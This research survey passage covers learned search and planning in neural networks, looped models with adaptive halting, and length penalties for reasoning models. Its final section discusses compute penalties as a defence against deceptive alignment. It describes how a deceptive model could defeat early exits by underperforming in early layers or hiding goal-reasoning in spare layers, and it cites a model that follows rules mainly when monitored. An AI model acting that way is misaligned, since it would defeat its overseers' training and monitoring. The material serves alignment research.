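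This is search in the narrow sense, but the agent does not list complete plans and score each one. An open 8 × 8 area has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, and 256 numbers, one for each of the four directions at each square, can represent parts of all of them at once. The agent does not appear to calculate the routes' lengths either. It usually chooses a shorter route because the parts built from each end meet sooner.

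Newer agents show how much this kind of planning depends on repetition. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares agents with about the same computing budget. Those that carried activations from one step to the next did best with two to four layers, while those without this memory benefited from more. A two-layer agent started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few steps. However, Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence that an agent without recurrence also plans, refining its plan from layer to layer.

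*Looped Actor* (2026) describes an agent that repeats its computation until its choice of action settles. On Sokoban levels it solved, the agent used about 6 loops with one push remaining and more than 10 with 19 remaining. Loops grew far more slowly than pushes, so the agent was not spending a fixed number of loops on each push. On levels it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to difficulty, whereas an exhaustive search would have taken longest on the levels where it found no solution.

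### Parallel search in graphs

Graphs allow a cleaner test because researchers can generate as many examples as they need. Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal. The model had to name the next point on a path to the goal. Most random graphs require looking only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly on deeper searches. The researchers therefore also generated graphs where each search depth was equally common and shortcuts did not help. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on new graphs of up to 41 points.

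To find out how the model did this, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, noted which changes affected the answer, and traced what information each important connection carried. They repeated this for 2,000 graphs, and in almost all of them the model used a procedure they call path merging. For each point, the model stores a set of other points reachable from it. If point 1 reaches point 3, and point 3 reaches point 5, the next layer can add point 5 to the set for point 1. The sets can double in size with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover paths of up to 2^6 = 64 steps.

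The trained model did not always merge the largest sets available. A model trained on depths up to 12 also worked at 13 and 14, but not beyond. It had more layers than its training examples required, so nothing in training pushed it to use its layers fully.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random initialisations for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger models reached a plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Networks have similar trouble with parity. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models, looped networks or a gradual increase in difficulty might do better.

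The training data can determine whether a network learns a search or a heuristic. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task for graphs in which no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart, which is 27 steps for three layers. Training favours the exact algorithm if most training graphs are within this limit, and a heuristic based on how many connections each point has if most exceed it. In experiments, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when graphs that exceeded the limit were removed from the training data.

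Some graphs also have a shortcut that makes search unnecessary. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers were almost perfect on grids but did not generalize on sets of separate chains. The suggested reason is that a few coordinates can describe a point's position on a grid, so the network can compare positions instead of following a path. High accuracy on a search problem is therefore weak evidence that the network is searching.

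More recent studies also find that depth limits how far ahead a network can search. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that small transformers learned to plan three steps ahead for most numbers of branches, but their success soon fell sharply as the number of steps or branches grew. The successful models seemed to work backwards from the goal. If paths split only on the way out from the start, each point has only one predecessor, so working backwards avoids comparing branches.

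*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a k-layer transformer that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. It proves that gradient-based training can find this construction, but only with carefully chosen data that include written intermediate steps.

### Gradient steps inside a forward pass

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the layers do this by running gradient descent on the examples. Suppose each example is a pair of numbers (x_i, y_i), and y is an unknown multiple w of x. If gradient descent on the squared error starts from w = 0 and takes one step of size η, its prediction for a new input x is

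prediction = η × Σ y_i × (x_i × x).

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input x with each earlier input x_i by multiplying them, then adds up the earlier answers y_i, each weighted by that product.

For instance, suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct w is 2, and η is 0.1. The first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The remaining errors are 1 and 2, so the second step adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5. Each further layer halves the distance between w and 2.

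Von Oswald and colleagues worked out this construction mathematically and also found it in trained networks, though they expected it to explain only a limited part of how language models learn from examples. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they extended the hypothesis to models that predict the next item in a sequence and called the result mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

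Later work has narrowed the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained network performs one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does something else. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes results in which each layer performs a modified gradient descent step that scales some directions more than others.

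The evidence is thinner for language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the case overwhelming for simple learning tasks but finds very little research on complex ones. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a finding that models do almost as well when the examples in the prompt have random labels. A model fitting those labels by gradient descent should do much worse, so in such cases the models may only be recognizing a task they already know.

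Even where the hypothesis holds, gradient descent is search only in the broad sense, because it keeps one solution and improves it. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a line to data this way is not agentic behaviour, unlike planning in Sokoban.

### How the networks compare with K, Kt and circuit size

| Network | Candidates | Sequential computation | Learned heuristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
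| Leela's policy network | evidence of two lines at once; effects up to seven moves ahead | 15 separate layers | exclude most lines and can overrule the look-ahead |
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess program | every legal move, one move deep | one forward pass per evaluation | supply the evaluation |
| Sokoban agent | overlapping parts of many routes | 9 layers per move, with reused weights | favour straight routes and break ties |
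| Graph transformer | paths from every point at once | 6 separate layers | few, because the training data made them useless |
| Gradient steps on examples | one, which improves with each step | one layer per step | set the size and direction of the steps |

None of these networks tests complete candidates one after another, apart from the short loop over legal moves that programmers put around the second one. Leela's fixed number of layers leaves no room in a forward pass for brute force at any useful depth, so it would be excluded under any of these measures. Its absence there therefore doesn't count against K and Kt, even though they allow crude search when inputs vary.

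The way Leela stores the rules is more informative. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, spread fairly evenly over the layers. This repetition fits circuit size better than K, although it was hard to avoid because the layers are separate. The engineers also gave each square a code for the squares a piece could reach from it, which makes the copies easier to learn.

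The Sokoban agent reuses the same few weights at every square and on every pass, which is closer to a short program with a time limit. But it is not the shortest program for the task. On simple zigzag levels, a version that researchers had adapted to larger boards solved every size up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16, however long it ran. A rule for extending a path needs no such limit, and Taufeeque and colleagues later got the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large. The agent had learned a general rule, but the strength of that rule was tuned to the 10 × 10 levels used in training.

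In the graph transformer, saving sequential steps seems to matter more than saving operations. A search outward from the start needs to visit each of the 41 points at most once, but might take 40 sequential steps. Path merging tracks up to 41 × 41 = 1,681 pairs of points, most of them irrelevant to the question, and finishes within six layers. The smallest circuit would probably avoid some of this work. A transformer processes every position in each layer anyway, so the extra work takes no extra time.

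Finding look-ahead in a trained network does not show that training favoured it because it is compact. Leela learned to imitate a tree search, so look-ahead helps it match its training targets whatever the network's inductive bias. The Sokoban agent applies the same weights to every square because its designers built it that way. Saparov and colleagues built their graphs so that heuristics would fail. Ye and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating these causes, since it kept the architecture fixed and changed only the size of the training graphs. The exact algorithm had the same length and used the same number of layers in both cases, but training favoured it only when it answered most of the examples correctly.

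## What happens when training charges for computation

Written reasoning and repeated layers both let a model compute for longer than a single forward pass allows. A model can also learn when to stop, so its runtime varies from input to input and training can penalize longer runtimes.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped language model called Ouro. The larger version runs through its 48 layers four times for each token (a word or part of one), for a total of 192 layers in sequence. But a 28-layer model that reasons in writing for 3,700 tokens passes through more than 100,000 layers in sequence, which allows searches that would never fit into a single pass.

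### A price per step

The simplest explicit penalty has the form

total = loss + λ × E[N],

where E[N] is the expected number of steps (loops or tokens) and λ is the price of one step. Every extra step costs the same, whereas Kt adds one bit per doubling. The formula also has no term for program length, so any preference for short programs has to come from gradient descent itself.

The example below uses invented figures, with the two rates set so that the rules of thumb pay the same under both.

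| Solution | Loss | Steps | Total at 0.01 per step | Total at 0.04 per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of thumb | 0.60 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Pruned search | 0.25 | 32 | **0.57** | 0.45 |
| Full search | 0.10 | 256 | 2.66 | **0.42** |

Training selects the pruned search under a linear penalty on computation and the full search under a logarithmic one. If training cannot find the pruned search, it selects the rules of thumb under the linear penalty. That penalty would then have to fall below about 0.0007 per step for training to select the full search.

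Alex Graves introduced a penalty of this kind in 2016 with adaptive computation time (ACT). *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes how ACT gives a recurrent network a unit that outputs a stopping probability after each step. The network halts once these probabilities add up to nearly 1, and a "ponder cost" penalizes the steps it takes. PonderNet (2021) instead learns a probability distribution over stopping times and is penalized for departing from a geometric distribution, in which each stopping time is less likely than the one before by a constant factor.

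PonderNet's penalty looks different but is also linear. In the version that Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, use, the factor is 3/4. The penalty then works out to

β × [ ln(4/3) × E[N] − H + constant ],

where β sets its strength and H measures how spread out the stopping times are. Each expected step costs 0.29β, and the model gets a discount for keeping its stopping time uncertain.

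### Looped language models with learned exits

Wu and colleagues trained looped models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with at most eight loops per token. In one experiment they varied ACT's ponder cost in models with 140 million parameters. The table gives the number of loops used under the strictest stopping threshold and the prediction error in bits per byte of text.

| Price per step | Loops used | Error |
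| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 7.99 | 1.203 |
| 0.01 | 7.35 | 1.205 |
| 0.03 | 7.38 | 1.206 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.253 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.253 |

Between 0.03 and 0.1, the model stopped using most of its loops. With a slightly looser threshold, the models in the last two rows used exactly one loop per token, with the same error.

The weights probably took over some of the work of the missing loops. A model trained with random numbers of loops scored 1.382 when stopped after one loop, much worse than 1.253. But that model had rarely stopped so early during training, and Wu and colleagues measured loss and loop counts, not what the loops computed. Predicting ordinary text may also require little sequential computation, in which case there was little search to remove.

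A penalty can also lower the predicted number of steps without saving any computation. Some of their models learned from a weighted average of the states after all eight loops. These models predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops on average, but actually ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops. The standard rule stops a token once its cumulative stopping probability reaches 90%, so a token with 18% of its probability on the last loop runs all eight, even if its predicted average is 3.7.

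Scoring the prediction after every loop fixed this only when the penalty on computation was high. With a low penalty, the expected number of loops climbed from about 3 to 5.55 during training. Each loop's score was weighted by its stopping probability, so the loops where the model was already most likely to stop received the most training. Zhu and colleagues describe the same feedback in Ouro. Later loops usually predict better, so probability shifts towards them, they receive more training, and eventually every token runs for the maximum number of loops. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) concludes more generally that a stopping rule shapes the computation as well as ending it, because it determines which depths receive training.

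With a penalty on computation ten times higher, tokens stopped after about three loops, and the model beat one that had no stopping rule and ran for the same number of loops. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the loop counts among tokens, the model lost about two-fifths of its lead, so it had been giving more loops to the tokens that benefited from them. This is evidence of greater efficiency. When they raised the penalty another tenfold, every token ran for practically the same small number of loops.

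Zhu and colleagues first trained Ouro with no penalty per loop, only a bonus for spreading out the stopping times. They then froze the language model and trained the exit gate alone to continue whenever another loop would lower the loss by more than about 0.005. This amounts to a linear penalty on loops, but with the other weights frozen it can only cut loops off, not improve them or move their results into the weights. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller Ouro model scored 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% with all four.

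The gate seems to stop tokens at the right loop. Wu and colleagues tested the larger Ouro model at a setting that stops very early and grouped tokens by the loop where the gate stopped them. Among tokens that ran more than one loop, the last loop lowered the loss by 1.1 to 1.7, while one more would have lowered it by less than 0.05. But at a more cautious setting that preserved quality, the gate skipped only about a tenth of the loops. Processing 32 tokens together reduced the saving to 1%, because the whole batch has to run until its last token stops.

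Running the model for more loops than it was trained with does not help on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version of the larger Ouro model scored 2% with one loop, 50.7% with three, 50.3% with four and 24.3% with eight. A search procedure that keeps its best candidate should not get worse with extra time. Musat's theorem covers looped networks that can run for as long as a program needs, and Ouro's training did not produce such a loop.

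Zhu and colleagues also found that small models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter with or without loops. But on long expressions in modular arithmetic, three layers repeated four times got 92% right, compared with 35% for twelve separate layers and 11% for three layers used once. Loops therefore help a model combine what it knows, and replacing them with stored results takes more parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a million unrelated 20-bit answers would need about 10 million parameters.

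None of these measurements show whether the loops contain a search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for one in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, by measuring its answer probabilities after every loop. The probabilities first spread over several answers and then concentrate on one, which the model later abandons in 32% of cases. Making the task easier shortened the exploratory phase by 54%. Shifting probabilities are weaker evidence of search than the route-building weights in Sokoban agents, since a network might revise its answer without evaluating alternatives. Still, repeating the measurements on models trained with computation penalties of different sizes could show whether a penalty shortens exploration or eliminates it.

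### Reasoning models with length penalties

For reasoning models, the usual penalty subtracts λ × length from the reward for a correct answer. If λ is 0.0003 per token, another 500 tokens lower the reward by 0.15, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) contrasts this with a budget shared by several problems, where extra tokens matter only if they leave too few for another answer. An earlier paper, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), gives 5,120 tokens for three problems as an example and reports that the shorter reasoning carried over to problems posed one at a time. The budget resembles the time limit in K^T, except that several problems share it.

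A badly designed penalty can encourage a model to skip the reasoning and guess. *HMPO* (2026) therefore rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes another failure, in Qwen3 models rewarded for short answers whether or not the answers were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning at first became shorter with no loss of correctness, but later grew longer again, mostly in wrong answers.

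*StartLux-Decision* (2026) shows that a tight limit on reasoning can lower accuracy. Its models make decisions that sometimes need long calculations, and they are penalized once their reasoning exceeds a budget. A 512-token budget roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy on paired questions to 52.9%. Without a penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but the reasoning was 40% longer and about a third of it failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. The 512-token budget therefore removed useful computation, and the weights did not make up for it. The developers chose a budget of 3,072 tokens to limit the losses on longer computations.

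When accuracy holds steady, the result is harder to interpret. The model might have cut useless text, found a more efficient method or learned to produce the answer without working it out. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. It tracked how confident a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was in the correct answer as the model wrote. Confidence typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, but the model went on to write about 3,700. The extra reasoning did more harm than good, reversing a correct answer on 21% of problems and correcting a wrong one on 5%.

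Length penalties and budgets for individual problems shortened only the longest reasoning. The point at which the model had the answer, as estimated from its confidence, did not move, as it should have if the model had learned a faster method or stored more results. This estimate is imperfect. Jayabahu and Adeleke found that on easy problems confidence often rose before any answer appeared in the text, apparently because the model was predicting the answer's format. They therefore also used a stricter test, which interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. Applying this test from the first token onwards, before and after training with a penalty, would be a good way to detect results that training had stored in the weights.

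Token counts alone cannot show what computation a model performed, because two pieces of reasoning of equal length can involve different computations. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compared the internal states of models as they reasoned about programming, mathematics and logic problems. The path through those states varied with the difficulty of the problem, even after correcting for length.

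The length of a model's reasoning may also reflect the examples it learned to imitate. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes transformers trained on the written steps of A* searches. On problems that should need very little computation, the models often kept writing long after a search would have stopped, and sometimes still found no solution. The researchers attribute the length of the reasoning largely to the training examples rather than the difficulty of the problem.

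A network trained on only the results of an external search can absorb much of what the search provides into its weights. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network did this by learning from Stockfish's evaluations, whether or not it looks ahead internally. A length penalty doesn't provide answers to learn from, so the model has to find a good answer by reasoning before training can reinforce a shorter route to it.

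### Why an added price does not reveal the built-in one

These experiments measure how training responds to an added penalty on computation. They only loosely constrain any penalty that gradient descent imposes on its own. Let c be this built-in penalty per token, and suppose that 100 extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points. If the model writes them when the added penalty λ is 0, then c must be below 0.0002. If it drops them when λ is 0.0003, then c + 0.0003 must be above 0.0002, so c is above −0.0001. It could therefore be zero, or negative if training favors longer reasoning. The two observations also do not show whether the built-in penalty is linear or logarithmic.

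Real cases are harder still, because nobody knows exactly how much each token helps. The looped models drifted towards their maximum depth, which suggests that any built-in penalty on loops is small, but their loss weighting also pushed them deeper. A penalty on tokens or loops has no counterpart within a single forward pass, where runtime is fixed.

### Speed penalties as a safety measure

In 2022, alignment researchers proposed charging for computation to prevent deception, since a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning about its own goals. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* starts with an idealized scheme called computational annealing. Training first considers only programs that use very little computation on average and then raises the limit slowly until one performs well. Retraining ever larger networks would be a crude way to do this, but an expensive one. Two practical versions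 resemble the looped models above:

- **Pondering:** The network feeds its output back into itself for a variable number of passes. Training either penalizes the average number or uses a second model to predict the fewest passes each task needs.
- **Early exits:** Several layers can each produce an answer, and the penalty is higher for later ones.

An already deceptive model could defeat early exits by deliberately doing badly in its first layers to get more computation. Counting whole passes is also a coarse way to measure computation. If a pass has 48 layers and the task needs 40 of them, the model can use the other eight to reason about its goals without increasing the count.

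The experiments with looped models also point to practical problems. Penalizing the predicted number of loops may not reduce the actual number, and roughly tripling the penalty weight can cut a model's loops from more than seven to fewer than two. Someone raising the weight gradually could therefore skip the level that removes deceptive reasoning but leaves useful computation intact.

*Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* raises another objection, that models biased towards less computation would perform too poorly to compete. This now looks too broad, because developers already use length penalties to save money. But *StartLux-Decision*'s losses on long calculations suggest that it holds for strict penalties.

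Even a well-chosen penalty runs into the problem behind Hubinger's reduction, that a fast search need not pick a fast program. If the search tests n candidates, its runtime is about

r = n × (m + f + l) + f*,

where m is the time to generate a candidate, f the time to run it, l the time to score it, and f* the time to run the chosen program at the end. Suppose n is 1,000, m and l are 100 steps each, and f and f* are 10,000. The total is 10.21 million steps, of which the chosen program's final run takes 0.1%. If testing one more candidate would uncover a program twice as fast, the search would spend 10,200 steps to save 5,000. A penalty on the total therefore discourages looking for the faster program.

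Researchers have suggested several ways to make a model's own search penalize computation as training does. One is to let each gate in a circuit send its output to only one place. Tasks then cannot share gates, so the smallest circuit for a set of tasks must contain the smallest circuit for each of them. But the circuit must also recompute an intermediate result every time it is used, which would probably rule out the general procedures that make a model useful on new problems.

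Another idea is to give the model a tool that tests candidate programs on the training examples, and to penalize the tool's computation much less than other computation. The chosen program would then account for more of the total penalty. But the model might run unrelated computation through the tool to avoid the full penalty. If generating candidates became the main source of the penalty, training would favor programs that are quick to generate, which tend to be simple.

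A third approach would have the model output the program it finds, so that training can penalize that program directly. However, a model that is given the problem first can compute the answer itself and output a program that just prints it.

None of these proposals included experiments on trained networks, and nobody appears to have tested since whether a compute penalty makes deception less likely. Researchers could start by repeating the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which Kimi K2.6 learned to follow rules mainly when monitored. They could add a penalty per token and see whether the gap between monitored and unmonitored behavior shrinks. The penalty might have to be large, because at 0.0003 per token, a 20-token check for monitoring would reduce the reward for a correct answer by only 0.6%.
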